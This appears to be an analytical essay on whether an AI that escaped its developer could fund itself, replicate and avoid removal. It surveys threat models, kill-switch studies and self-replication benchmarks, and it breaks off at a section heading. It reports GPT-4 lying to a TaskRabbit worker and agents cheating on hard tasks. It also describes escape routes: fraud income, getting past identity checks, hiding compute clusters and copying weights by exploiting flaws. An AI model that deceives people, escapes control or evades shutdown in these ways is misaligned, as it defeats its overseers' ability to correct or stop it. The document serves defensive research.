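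A company today can offer its AI a lot, including compute, electricity and people who repair the machines, and it can also make threats. In Thompson's simplest model, an AI that wants zinc can buy it or steal it, and people can then punish a theft or let it pass. If buying is worth 5 to the AI, an unpunished theft 8 and a punished theft minus 3, the AI will steal when it expects to get away with it and buy when it doesn't. Its expectation depends on how much people would lose by punishing it. If a company would lose more by shutting down a thieving AI than it lost from the theft, the AI has reason to doubt that the company will do it.

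Any deal also needs a counterparty. Variengien (2026), in *Human organisations as an intuition pump for AI's unit of agency*, points out that "an AI" can mean the weights, one running copy or a persona that several models share, and that none makes it clear who is making a deal. He suggests treating a group of AI copies that act together as an organisation. A company can sign a contract with another company because the law determines who is bound by it and who pays if it is broken. But if one copy of a model promises to stay on the company's servers, it isn't obvious that a second copy, or next year's version, has promised anything.

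### Assadi's case for giving AIs property

Unlike bees and beekeepers, people and AIs could live under the same property law. Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers, proposes this in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a February 2026 episode of the podcast AXRP. He would give AIs with lasting goals the right to refuse work, earn wages and own things. The same laws would then protect their savings and people's, so AIs that attacked human property would endanger their own. He doesn't assume that people will still do useful work, since they could live off income from land and shares.

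Assadi uses Alaska to explain why a powerful majority might leave a weak minority's property alone. The other 49 states could amend the constitution and divide up roughly a trillion dollars' worth of Alaskan property. He argues that they refrain partly because everybody would wonder who was next, and people who expect to lose what they build have little reason to build it. He also points to Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks confiscated most land and factories. Industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent.

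The programme's host, Daniel Filan, objected that Alaskans do useful work and are much like other Americans. If people produced nothing, he said, AIs could agree to take property only from the useless. Assadi replied that each generation of AIs will expect a better one to replace it, so a rule that the useless forfeit their savings would threaten nearly all of them. The best AIs might not fear this, but they could still need the labour of weaker ones, which might refuse to work or demand more pay. Filan pointed out that the best AIs would have a temptation no human conqueror has had, because they could kill the weaker AIs and run copies of themselves on the same computers. Assadi thought the weaker ones might threaten to destroy the computers first.

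Filan also raised the treatment of animals. Assadi answered much as Grace had, that animals cannot understand an offer. He added that a man selling ice cream on a beach may have no idea how Amazon works, yet Amazon doesn't take his stock. People might likewise keep the kinds of property they understand, even if AIs had arrangements with each other that no human could follow. But the ice-cream seller also has the police, so the example shows that weak parties can be safe under laws that somebody enforces. This is less reassuring in Assadi's future, where the AIs might be the ones enforcing the laws.

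Assadi had more difficulty with the example of pigs. Filan said that pigs plainly don't want to die, and that people eat them anyway without worrying that AIs might follow their example. Assadi replied that pigs don't observe any rule against killing either, and that most people have never thought about how future AIs will behave. He added that perhaps he should become a vegetarian again.

The historical cases are mixed. Assadi argues that conquerors have seldom taken everything, and notes that the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobility. He treats the near-extinction of the Tasmanians after British settlement as the closest case to what people fear from AI, and attributes it to an enormous gap in technology and the lack of any shared property system. The Cherokee are a harder case for him because they adopted American-style farming and government, and the United States under Andrew Jackson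 took their land anyway. Assadi calls this irrational, because it taught tribes further west not to trust the United States. But the United States kept the land, and white Americans kept trusting their own title deeds. They restricted whose property rights counted, which is what Filan feared AIs would do.

Filan also worried that if one AI seized some human property, the others would have less reason to hold back. He imagined each AI having a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing property unprompted. With 140 such AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one would do so is about 50 per cent. Assadi found this somewhat concerning and suggested that AIs might police each other. He puts the risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction at roughly 5 to 10 per cent under his proposal, and perhaps twice that without it. He says property rights would be little help against a single AI, or a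 well-coordinated group, that quickly outgrew the rest of the world economy and didn't need it.

The proposal gives an AI a reason to respect a company's ownership of its servers, but it requires the company to give up ownership of the AI. That is awkward for a company that wants to keep its AI, because an AI with wages and a right to refuse work could resign and rent computers elsewhere without breaking into anything. AIs also have no savings to protect at present, so the reason Assadi gives for respecting property doesn't yet apply to them.

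### Indifference can work either way

An AI could ignore a company without hating it, but indifference doesn't always lead to harm. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *what would power seeking misaligned agi actually do*, imagines bees in 10,000 BC worrying that humans will become powerful and wipe them out. The worry would be reasonable, but people came to understand pollination and now have good reason to protect bees. The essay argues that powerful creatures mostly cooperate with weaker ones (as people do with bees), avoid them (jellyfish) or ignore them (plankton). Becoming more capable needn't change this, because it makes rivals easier to avoid as well as easier to destroy.

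This reasoning is flawed because it counts species without considering whether they compete with people. People ignore plankton largely because the two rarely compete, whereas an AI and its company would compete over what runs on the company's chips, and the company can retrain or delete the AI. Even according to the essay, people have harmed many rainforest species without meaning to. Similarly, people look after honeybees, but farms and cities have destroyed the habitat of many wild bees that nobody was thinking about.

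Still, the essay shows a gap in the beekeeping comparison. Indifference to a company's rules removes one reason for an AI to stay without giving it a reason to leave. Beekeepers open hives because they want honey. Most other people feel no more obligation to bees than beekeepers do, but they never open a hive.

### What connects an AI to people

People can influence what an AI cares about, whereas bees had no influence on what beekeepers care about. Companies train their models on human writing, which is full of promises, contracts and thefts, and then train them further to follow instructions. A model therefore starts out with the idea of ownership and, if the training works, some tendency to respect it. However, a model can understand ownership without caring about it.

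These influences may weaken as AI systems become more capable. Assadi expects the values of AIs to drift away from those of the first models as people build and copy new kinds. Greater ability doesn't cause this drift by itself, though. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which people usually cite as a reason to worry, also allows for a highly intelligent system that wants to keep its agreements. A more capable AI would understand agreements at least as well, but it may have less to lose by breaking them if it becomes too strong for anybody to punish.

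An AI's dependence on human industry is the connection to people that greater ability could most clearly break. Unlike a beekeeper's mind, which bees can't switch off, an AI runs on chips that people make, in buildings where people maintain the power and cooling. An escaped model would still depend on people because it would need somebody else's data centre. Tallinn told Manifold that people can still shut AI down only because it cannot yet build and maintain its own infrastructure, and that companies have a strong economic incentive to take people out of that work. Replacing them would require robots, factories and power stations as well as software, so it would probably take longer than learning to escape from a server.

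The comparison with bees correctly implies that an AI won't automatically respect a company's authority. Training, a good bargain or a credible threat might lead it to do so, but a court ruling or a record of share ownership won't be enough on its own. This is a reason to call escape the default, in the sense that it could happen without precautions. It doesn't show that an AI would leave, or that greater ability would eventually make it leave whatever people did. Beekeepers stay and manage the hive, which is more like an AI taking over its company from inside than escaping.

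## 2021 to 2026: whether an escaped AI could pay its way, grow and avoid removal

An AI that escaped its company would start with only its own weights, whatever money it could get, and perhaps a few dozen chips. The company would keep its data centres, staff and bank accounts, and normally other copies of the same model. The company might well have 100 to 1,000,000 times the resources of the escaped copy, so escape alone would give the model control of very little.

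Some analysts worry more about how long an escaped AI could last than about how it gets out. In November 2026, the Washington think tank CNAS published *Sovereign Agents*, which argues that the next big risk comes from agents that never stop, rather than from agents that go rogue on a task, according to Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026). To last, an escaped model would have to earn enough to pay for its chips and replace the ones it lost.

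### How a poor fugitive might catch up

An employee who left a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million would have a ten-thousandth of the fund's wealth. If the employee's money doubled every year relative to the fund's, it would catch up in a little over 13 years. At more ordinary rates, such as 10 per cent a year against the fund's 5, it would take almost 200 years. An escaped model that started equally far behind its company would have to grow far faster than the company for a long time to catch up, while the company and the police tried to stop it.

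But the employee might also know the fund's trading strategies, which could be worth much more than $100 million. Similarly, an escaped model could in theory sell its own weights, which may be the most valuable thing the company has. Suppose a company spends $1 trillion on a model and expects to earn $1 trillion to $3 trillion as its only seller. If a second seller would halve the total profit, and a rival firm expected to win between 10 and 50 per cent of what was left, the weights would be worth $50 billion to $750 billion to that firm.

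The sale would be difficult in practice. Two firms selling the same product can undercut each other until neither makes much profit, so competition might eliminate far more than half of it. The buyer would have to hide the theft from courts, customers and its own staff. It would also have little reason to pay in full, because it could run the model without the seller's help once it had the weights.

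Comparing wealth may be the wrong test, because people can lose control of money and machines they legally own. An AI good enough at hacking and deception might disable its company's data centres, or get officials to act for it without realising it. Cortés and Pizarro each set out with only a few hundred Spaniards and conquered an empire, but they also had many thousands of local allies, and smallpox had weakened both empires.

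The company might also get less work out of each of its copies than the escaped one could do on its own, because it has to obey the law and may have to slow its copies down to check their work. Researchers call the output lost to such precautions an alignment tax. To cancel out even a hundredfold lead, the tax would have to take 99 per cent of what the company's copies could otherwise do. That seems likely only if those copies were refusing to work or secretly helping the escaped one.

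An AI that could sabotage much richer opponents, or sell its weights and collect payment, might therefore catch up. Doing so would take far more ability than escaping and keeping a few machines running.

### METR's rogue replication scenario

METR, the testing organisation, examined the more modest case in a threat model published in November 2024. In this scenario, which it called "rogue replication", agents that nobody controls earn money, acquire compute, copy themselves and hide. This could start with a model escaping by itself, thieves stealing the weights or a company releasing them. METR found no decisive obstacle to the number of such agents growing large.

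METR considered whether agents could earn money through business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals pose as a manager or supplier and persuade a company's staff to send them money. It estimated that agents with 5 per cent of this market would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year, which is possible but looks generous. Victims in the United States reported about $2.9 billion in losses from this fraud to the FBI in 2023, and 5 per cent of that is about $145 million, so the estimate relies on large losses that happened elsewhere or went unreported. The agents would also have to take their share from criminals who can use AI models themselves, and banks can sometimes freeze a payment if the victim reports it quickly.

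Ordinary paid work might be a steadier source of money. But a bank account has to belong to a person or a registered organisation, so an AI would need to use somebody else's name. North Korean operatives have used false identities to get remote IT jobs at more than 320 companies, with AI tools doing much of the work. However, they needed accomplices in the United States to look after the laptops employers sent, and investigators could find and arrest those people. Cryptocurrency can be used without a bank account, but most of it leaves a public record of payments, which the police have become good at tracing.

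An agent with money would still need a willing supplier of chips. Large cloud companies check customers' identities and look for unusual activity. Smaller markets that accept cryptocurrency may check less, but they have far fewer chips. Reserving a large cluster for months usually involves a registered company and a credit check. METR thought that shell companies could probably get past basic checks. It also thought that agents could buy gaming chips from shops, and estimated that these made up about a tenth of the world's capacity for running models. A human helper would have to collect and install the chips, though, and might go to the police or steal them. Hijacking other people's cloud accounts would need no helpers, but the owners would eventually see the bill.

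The agents could make removal harder by spreading themselves over many small clusters. METR consulted specialists and concluded that competent agents could probably hide most of the clusters. This is plausible, since hacker groups have often survived determined efforts to shut them down. But it is hard to hide and grow at the same time, because a cluster that commits enough fraud to pay for more chips leaves more evidence than one that does almost nothing.

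METR set the threshold for a large population of rogue agents at 10,000 H100-equivalents, and its researchers disagreed about whether the agents would reach it. Renting that many chips at an assumed $2.50 an hour each would cost $219 million a year, roughly what METR thought the agents could earn from fraud. So money might not be the main obstacle. It is less clear that suppliers and investigators would let the agents keep that many chips.

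METR nevertheless gave rogue replication a lower priority than other threats, and there is a good case for doing so. Agents with a few thousand chips could not easily train better versions of themselves, so legitimate developers would probably pull further ahead of them. Criminals could do much of the same damage by deliberately using the same models. And a model that still has access to its company's systems may have more opportunities to cause harm than one that has escaped.

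METR has since shifted its attention towards AI companies themselves. Its *Progress Report* (2025) describes plans to assess the near-term risk of loss of control across the industry and to measure how well automated monitoring works. In 2026 METR reported on whether AI systems could already start rogue deployments inside AI companies, and 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* discusses the results. The METR report found that agents "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. This is evidence about how models behave on hard tasks, but it is little evidence about whether a model could support itself outside an AI company.

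### How many chips, and how fast

A hypothetical model with five terabytes of weights would need eight standard machines to run. Each machine has eight H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece, or 640 gigabytes in total. Together, the eight machines would have 120 gigabytes left for the text the model is working on. Their 64 chips would cost $1.9 million to buy, at an assumed $30,000 each, or $1.4 million a year to rent, at $2.50 an hour each.

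This is less restrictive than it sounds, because one loaded copy can work on many tasks at once. But it still rules out most of the computers that an ordinary worm can infect. A copy would need 209 good gaming chips with 24 gigabytes of memory each, and the chips would have to exchange data over home internet connections for every word the model produced. An escaped model could run a much smaller model on such machines instead, but the smaller model would probably earn less and make more mistakes.

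Whether the population then grows depends on earnings, chip prices and losses. As another illustration, assume that the model can copy itself and that it spends everything it earns on more chips. Then, for each month:

growth = (net earnings per chip ÷ price of a chip) − share of chips lost to removal

Suppose an escaped model has 640 chips, enough to run ten copies, and each chip earns $3,000 a month after electricity and other costs, which is 10 per cent of the chip's price. The model spends all these earnings on more chips. If it loses 4 per cent of its chips each month, the total grows by 6 per cent a month and reaches 10,000 in about four years. If investigators and cloud companies remove 20 per cent a month instead, the total shrinks by 10 per cent a month. After 22 months the model has fewer than 64 chips, too few to run one copy.

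The earnings in this example are optimistic. At $2.50 an hour, a chip rents for about $1,800 a month, so renting out chips legally earns around 6 per cent of their price a month before electricity. To make $3,000 after costs, the escaped model would need a much more profitable activity, such as fraud. If it could earn only 6 per cent, losing one chip in 16 each month would stop it growing.

Even if the population grows, it would hold only a small share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimated in January 2026 that the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents, and the total has risen since. Ten thousand H100-equivalents is less than 0.07 per cent of that. At 6 per cent growth a month, the escaped model's chips would double about once a year, so the model's share would fall if the world's supply doubled faster. The model could still do a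 great deal of harm through crime, but it would need something like a very large theft to compete with the AI companies.

### A minimum size for growth

The growth formula assumes that each chip earns the same amount whether the model has 64 or 64,000. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, use an idea from ecology to consider what might happen if agents became more effective in larger groups. In 1932, Allee and Bowen found that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. In some species, cooperation matters so much that a small population dies out while a large one grows, which ecologists call a strong Allee effect.

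Crawley and Tanaka count active AI systems, not machines. Their agents repeatedly try to add to their number, for instance by running open-weight models on stolen compute or by recruiting agents that are already at work. In each round, the population loses a fraction μ of its members. If an attempt succeeds, it adds κ new agents for every existing one. With N agents and a probability p of success, the expected change in one round is roughly:

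N × (κp − μ)

The population grows if p is greater than μ/κ. When agents work separately, p does not depend on how many there are, so a population that is too weak to grow will shrink whether it has ten members or 10,000. When they divide up the work and share discoveries, p rises with N:

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (N/N₀)^(−β)

Here p₀ is the success rate of a group of N₀ agents in a test, and β measures how much agents gain from collaboration. Crawley and Tanaka derive the formula by treating each attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Searching one step deeper multiplies the work, so extra agents bring diminishing returns.

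In their example, a group of 16 agents succeeds 10 per cent of the time but needs to succeed 20 per cent of the time to make up for its losses, so it declines. They set β at 0.035, so each doubling of the population reduces the chance of failure by only about 2.4 per cent. These reductions accumulate, and a population of more than about 463 agents grows even though no individual agent is more capable.

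Crawley and Tanaka conclude that testing a small group of agents cannot show that a large one is safe. They recommend "population pacing", in which companies increase the number of agents gradually, measure how their joint abilities change, and repeat the measurements for each new generation of models. They note that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem but has published results on cybersecurity tasks only for groups of up to 16.

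Some indirect evidence supports the way their formula treats collaboration. They cite work by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents completed more steps of a simulated cyberattack as they used more computation, with diminishing returns. They also cite a similar pattern on software tasks with up to 1,024 agents. But neither result measures how well agents can increase their own numbers.

The threshold is also extremely sensitive to the numbers, which Crawley and Tanaka chose only as an illustration. Doubling β to 0.07 lowers it from 463 agents to about 86, and halving β raises it to about 13,400. If the population lost agents 50 per cent faster, it would need a success rate of 30 per cent, and the threshold would rise to about 21,000. Crawley and Tanaka call their theory a toy model and say it does not establish whether any current population is near a threshold. They also assume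 that the supply of computers never runs short and that large groups are no easier to detect than small ones, though 10,000 agents breaking into computers would probably attract much more attention than ten.

If real agents do have such a threshold, a single escaped copy would probably start far below it and die out. The danger would be greater if thousands of cooperating agents left together, because a company would already have assembled a population large enough to grow. A threshold would also make removal easier, because defenders would only have to find enough of the agents to make the rest decline.

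### A program that pays its own rent

Software can manage a budget and replace its own servers without being intelligent. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) describes a network of rented servers that distributes freely licensed videos. Each server has a Bitcoin wallet and applies fixed rules every 12 hours. If it has less than 30 days of rent in hand, it buys more. If it can pay for a new server and still afford, typically, another 90 days of its own rent, it sets one up, installs the program there and sends it 40 per cent of its remaining Bitcoin. A server within two days of running out sends its money to the richest server it can find and lets its lease expire.

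Dogariu and Pouwelse tested the program on replicas of the Bitcoin network and of a market that rents out servers. Starting with €10,000 and no income, the program's network grew to 33 servers before the money ran out on day 153. With simulated income, it kept 40 to 80 servers running over 510 days, during which 268 new ones started and 190 shut down. The network could survive these losses because any server with spare money could create a replacement.

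Each server also inherited a level of caution, which changed slightly at random with each copy and determined how much money the server kept in reserve before copying itself. Cautious servers did no better when income stopped, although Dogariu and Pouwelse had expected them to. Selection therefore favoured less cautious servers, which multiplied faster when income was high. Something similar might happen among escaped AI systems if they varied in how readily they copied themselves, but a small simulation of video servers is weak evidence for that.

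The program shows that paying rent and creating new servers can be automated, but not that an escaped model could afford to do it. Dogariu and Pouwelse supplied the income themselves, and an ordinary server costs far less than 64 H100s, which would cost about $117,000 a month at $2.50 an hour each. Whoever controls the network's code could also stop every server, because each one checks for new code once a minute and installs whatever it finds.

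### Lessons from botnets

The closest precedent for removing an escaped AI is the removal of botnets, networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely. In October 2020 Microsoft and its partners acted against a botnet called TrickBot, and within about a week Microsoft said they had disabled 94 per cent of its critical infrastructure. TrickBot's operators kept it going into the following year. In January 2021 police in several countries seized the servers behind another botnet, Emotet, and then used them to remove the program from infected machines, but Emotet was back by November. In August 2023 the FBI and its partners took over Qakbot, which had infected more than 700,000 computers, but a new version appeared that December.

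These operations reached a great many machines but left most of the people behind the botnets free to rebuild. Defenders would have an advantage against an escaped AI, because it could not do anything without chips to run on, whereas criminals keep their skills when they lose their servers. But investigators would also have to deal with every stored copy of the weights, because a person or another running copy could load it onto new machines.

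Leftover copies of malicious software are not always a serious danger. Conficker, a worm that first appeared in 2008, was still on hundreds of thousands of computers years later, but by then it was mostly a nuisance. Leftover copies of a capable model could be more troublesome because they might find new ways to break in, though they would still have to pay for the chips they run on.

### Checking who rents the chips

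Investigators would make little progress if an escaped AI could replace every machine they took away. Governments could require companies that rent out AI chips to verify their customers' identities, as banks already must. Such checks are uneven now, and some providers have rented out machines with eight H100s without asking for proof of identity.

An AI with stolen documents or a paid helper might pass an identity check, but the check would still make each new cluster slower and more expensive to get, and it would give investigators a name or a payment to follow. Checks would be much less effective if some countries refused to require them, since an escaped AI could rent chips from anywhere.

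In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule on Chinese companies' remote access to computing, according to CNAS. The rule addresses a different problem from an escaped AI, and would help against one only if it led providers to find out more about who their customers really are.

### Turning off a known machine

Even if officials knew where an escaped AI was running, they might struggle to turn it off. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes six increasingly drastic responses and how each could fail.

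| Response | Who would have to act | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the activity | The developer or the firm using the model | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnect the AI and cancel its passwords | The developer or cloud provider | The AI has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
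| Shut down the data centre | The data centre's operator | The operator refuses or does not respond, and a court order takes time |
| Cut the data centre's network connections | Internet and data centre companies | Many firms have to cooperate, and missing one connection is a problem |
| Cut the electricity | The power company or government | Backup power keeps the machines running, or the AI has chips abroad |

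Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut an AI's power at short notice. Even a successful order might have no immediate effect, since in two recent cases backup power kept data centres running after they lost their connection to the grid.

They focus on a moderately dangerous system because officials might disregard the legal obstacles in an obvious emergency. In their example, a firm adapts a licensed model for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented machines. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts money from them disguised as consulting fees. It sends the firm false records, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The original developer has no control over the adapted model or the machines, so it cannot switch the agent off.

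Colgan and colleagues think the courts would be the most realistic way to stop such a system if the companies involved did not act voluntarily. That could take too long if the agent were able to move. They acknowledge that cutting the power is unlikely to work against an agent that can set itself up elsewhere before the order arrives. Running a model takes much less compute than training it, so the agent could run in many more places, which are smaller and harder to find.

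### Stopping an AI that has spread worldwide

The options for removing an AI become much worse once it has spread around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, considers three extreme ones: destroying electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, shutting down the global internet, and deploying specialised AI tools against the rogue system. Vermeer chose measures that a government could, in principle, take quickly and without other countries' help, and he describes the study as preliminary.

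A nuclear explosion high above the ground would produce the pulse. In a 1962 test called Starfish Prime, the United States exploded a 1.45-megaton bomb 250 miles above the Pacific, and the pulse put out streetlights in Hawaii. *How to kill a rogue AI*, an article about Vermeer's study, estimates that it would take 50 to 100 detonations to cover the United States. These would damage power grids, hospitals and telephone networks as well as the AI's chips, and another nuclear power might mistake them for the start of a war.

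Shutting down the internet would also cause enormous harm, and it may not be possible. Undersea cables carry most traffic between continents, but according to the article, there are too many cables and alternative routes for anyone to cut them all. Even a complete shutdown would leave the AI's chips switched on, so its copies could keep running and reconnect later.

Specialised AI tools might do less damage, but a program that could hunt a capable AI across other people's computers would need many of the same abilities as its target. If something went wrong, its makers could end up with two systems they could not control.

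A government would therefore need to be very sure what it was dealing with before it tried any of these. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to work out who was responsible, because the answer would affect how other countries responded. This could be difficult in a real attack, since an escaped AI might use the same methods as a foreign intelligence service, or a tool that such a service had lost control of.

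### Cheaper defences

The most useful defences have to be ready before an escape. AI companies can guard their weights more closely and give defenders first access to powerful hacking models. Software makers can use those models to find and fix flaws. Small utilities and hospitals are often slow to install fixes, so they may need public money and technical help.

Companies and governments can also improve detection by sharing evidence of attacks by AI agents and setting up decoy computers that no legitimate user has reason to enter. Cloud providers can then close an identified agent's accounts, and financial companies can freeze its money. Governments that build their own hacking agents have a particular responsibility, because an agent designed to hide and survive would be especially hard to remove if it escaped. They can build in a way to disable the agent and test whether that method still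 works after the agent has changed its own software.

Nobody has shown how well these measures would work together against a capable agent that was trying to avoid them. But they could stop the population from growing without catching every copy. In the illustrative case where each chip earned 10 per cent of its price every month, growth would stop if the population lost one chip in ten a month. If fraud became less profitable or chips became harder to buy, defenders would need to find even fewer.

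## 2023 to 2026: tests of whether models can copy themselves to other computers

An escaped AI can replace the machines it loses only if it can set itself up on new ones. Researchers have tested this ability since 2023. The first agents completed only the simplest steps, but by May 2026 a small open-weight model had copied itself to servers in three countries in under three hours.

In nearly all of these tests, the researchers told the models what to do, so the results show whether models could replicate, not whether they would. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the ability into two parts. The model has to hack into another computer, then copy its weights, harness and instructions there and get the copy working. Most of the tests made at least one of these parts easy.

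### GPT-4 and the first twelve tasks

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it let the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose testing team later became METR, check whether an early version could gain resources and copy itself. The team tested it on steps such as installing an open-source language model on a new server, tricking a particular person with a fake message, and hiding its traces. They concluded that it was ineffective at copying itself.

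People mostly remember the trial for an episode in which the model, with a researcher's help, hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment. The lie worked, but getting past a CAPTCHA is a small part of what a model would have to do to keep running outside its company.

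Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, from the same team, ran a more systematic test later that year. They used the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for an AI's combined ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new problems. They built four simple agents from versions of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and gave them 12 tasks, ranging from finding a password in a set of files to setting up a copy of the agent on another server. The agents completed only the easiest tasks.

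Kinniment and colleagues found this only somewhat reassuring, because they thought the next generation of models might succeed. They also warned that once a system could replicate and adapt, it might become much harder to put limits on what else it could do.

### Copying without breaking in

In December 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai claimed that AI systems had already crossed the "red line" of self-replication. The team told two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion, to copy themselves. Llama produced a separate running copy in 50 per cent of trials and Qwen in 90 per cent. In March 2025 the team reported that 11 of 32 AI systems could copy themselves, including some small enough to run on a personal computer.

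These figures surprised people because OpenAI and Google had tested stronger models and found little cause for concern. The two sets of tests probably involved different tasks. The Fudan models already had access to the place where the copy would run, and they could read their own weights as ordinary files. They only had to install software, which a competent administrator could do with a short script, and didn't have to break in, earn money or hide.

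The models planned the installation themselves and changed their approach when something went wrong, so the result wasn't trivial. But they demonstrated much less than the ability that Kinniment and colleagues had defined, which includes finding resources. The result was better evidence about how to interpret failed tests. With a suitable harness, fairly weak models did a job that people had assumed was beyond much stronger ones, so a model that fails a replication test may only have had a poor harness. Air and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the Fudan team's success with an even smaller Qwen model, which had 32 billion weights and copied itself in 70 per cent of trials.

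Researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory came closer to testing whether models would choose to replicate. They gave models access to a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines where software can start extra copies of a program when demand rises. According to Air and colleagues' summary, more than half of the models tried to replicate themselves under operational pressure. Starting more copies is a normal response to heavy demand, so the behaviour looks more like bad judgement about how many copies to run than an attempt to escape. The laboratory's risk report of July 2025 put most models in its green zone for self-replication, the safest of three, and some reasoning models in the yellow zone.

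### RepliBench and the steps that failed

In April 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 families. They divided the steps a model would need to take to replicate without human control into four areas: getting money and computing power, copying its weights out of the company, installing itself on new machines, and staying there for a long time. They tested five leading models and concluded that none posed a credible threat of self-replication yet, although the models succeeded at many of the steps and were improving quickly.

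The best of the five, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed 15 of the 20 task families, and nine when tested on the hardest versions of the tasks. The standard was lenient, because a pass meant a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only 7 per cent of the time would pass. A model could apply for cloud accounts many times, but it might get only one chance to take its weights from a guarded server, so the leniency matters more for that step.

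The models could rent machines from cloud companies and copy weights out past simple security. They had trouble passing identity checks at banks and some cloud companies, and setting up copies that kept running reliably. AISI found a similar pattern in the seven models it tested, which did well at obtaining compute but struggled to install themselves on it and keep their access. One of the harder tasks, "Recursive Replication", required an agent to copy itself onto a network of machines and then tested whether a copy could do the same.

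RepliBench tested the steps separately, and AISI said that a model that passed every one might still not manage the whole sequence. An agent doing everything in one go has to remember what it learned early on and notice when an earlier mistake has ruined a later step. But a real agent might also find a route that the task designers didn't think of.

Air and colleagues cite AISI's December 2025 figures, which show that models' success rate on its self-replication tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. In the same period, AISI saw no model try to replicate spontaneously during its tests.

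### Hacking and copying in a single run

Air and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit Palisade Research, tested the two parts of the ability together. In each run, an agent started on a computer that also held a model's files. It had to take over a second computer, which ran a website with a security flaw, then copy the model there, install the software needed to run it, and check that the copy answered. In most runs, the two computers were closed-off parts of one physical server. The researchers gave the agent one set of instructions at the start and left it to work out the rest. They ran more than 1,000 experiments.

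The table shows the results for the Claude and Qwen models, excluding runs in which the model refused the task. The number before the B in each Qwen model's name is its size in billions of weights.

| Model | Weights it had to copy | Runs without a refusal | Took full control of the target | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen's | 36 | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen's | 37 | 37 | 6 (16%) |
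| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 36 | 35 | 29 (81%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 47 | 30 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 25 | 9 | 0 (0%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 31 | 25 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 48 | 28 | 16 (33%) |

OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never produced a working copy, but GPT-5.4, from March 2026, did so in 12 of 36 runs.

Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so the rise from 6 to 81 per cent took nine months. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes an outside expert, Casanova-Mazet, who considered this trajectory the new part of the study. The models improved at the steps that come after hacking. Opus 4, the oldest Claude model tested, already took control of the target every time it tried, but it usually failed to move the model's files afterwards, succeeding in only eight runs.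 Opus 4.5 moved them in 32 of its 37 runs but seldom got the copy to answer. The targets were too easy to measure how quickly models are getting better at breaking into well-defended computers.

The 81 per cent figure is also for installing a different model, so it isn't strictly a rate of self-replication. Claude and GPT models run on their companies' servers and have no access to their own weights, so Palisade had them install the 122-billion-weight Qwen model. If Claude did this outside a laboratory, the result would be a Qwen agent with Claude's instructions, and Anthropic could still switch Claude off. In the argument from instrumental goals, a system wants copies so that something with the same aims survives, but the Qwen agent would not inherit whatever aims Claude's own training had given it. The 33 per cent figure for Qwen3.6-27B is lower but is better evidence of self-replication,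 since that model copied its own weights.

Leaving out refusals also raises some of the rates. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of its 82 runs, so it produced a working copy in about 15 per cent of all its runs. The largest Qwen model refused 77 of 124, and counting those lowers its rate from 19 to 7 per cent. Palisade's choice makes sense for measuring ability, especially with open-weight models, because anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. Refusals matter more when only the company has the weights, although Air and colleagues found the refusals inconsistent.

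They also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They rented four machines from three providers and started Qwen3.6-27B on the one in Canada. It copied itself to the machine in the United States, that copy copied itself to Finland, and the next copied itself to India. Each time, the model had to exploit a different flaw, and it passed the original instructions on to the new copy. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and then the researchers stopped it.

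Palisade had arranged for the next target to appear under the same name every time, so no copy had to search for it. If each step succeeded 33 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a chain of three would succeed about 4 per cent of the time. But a copy that fails can often try again, so a single failure doesn't necessarily end the spread.

The researchers made the task easy in several other ways. Each target had a single, simple flaw and no firewall or intrusion detection. It also stored a login for the whole machine where an intruder could find it, which real websites rarely do. Every target had enough disk space and the right chips to run the model. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck for a real replicator would probably be finding machines with this hardware that are both reachable over the internet and vulnerable.

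They are more worried about speed. A new copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, whereas companies typically take ten days to detect an intruder. This comparison probably makes the agents look harder to catch than they would be. A transfer of 119 gigabytes followed by heavy use of expensive chips is easier to notice than a stolen password, even if some of this activity resembles ordinary AI work.

### A worm that runs on captured machines

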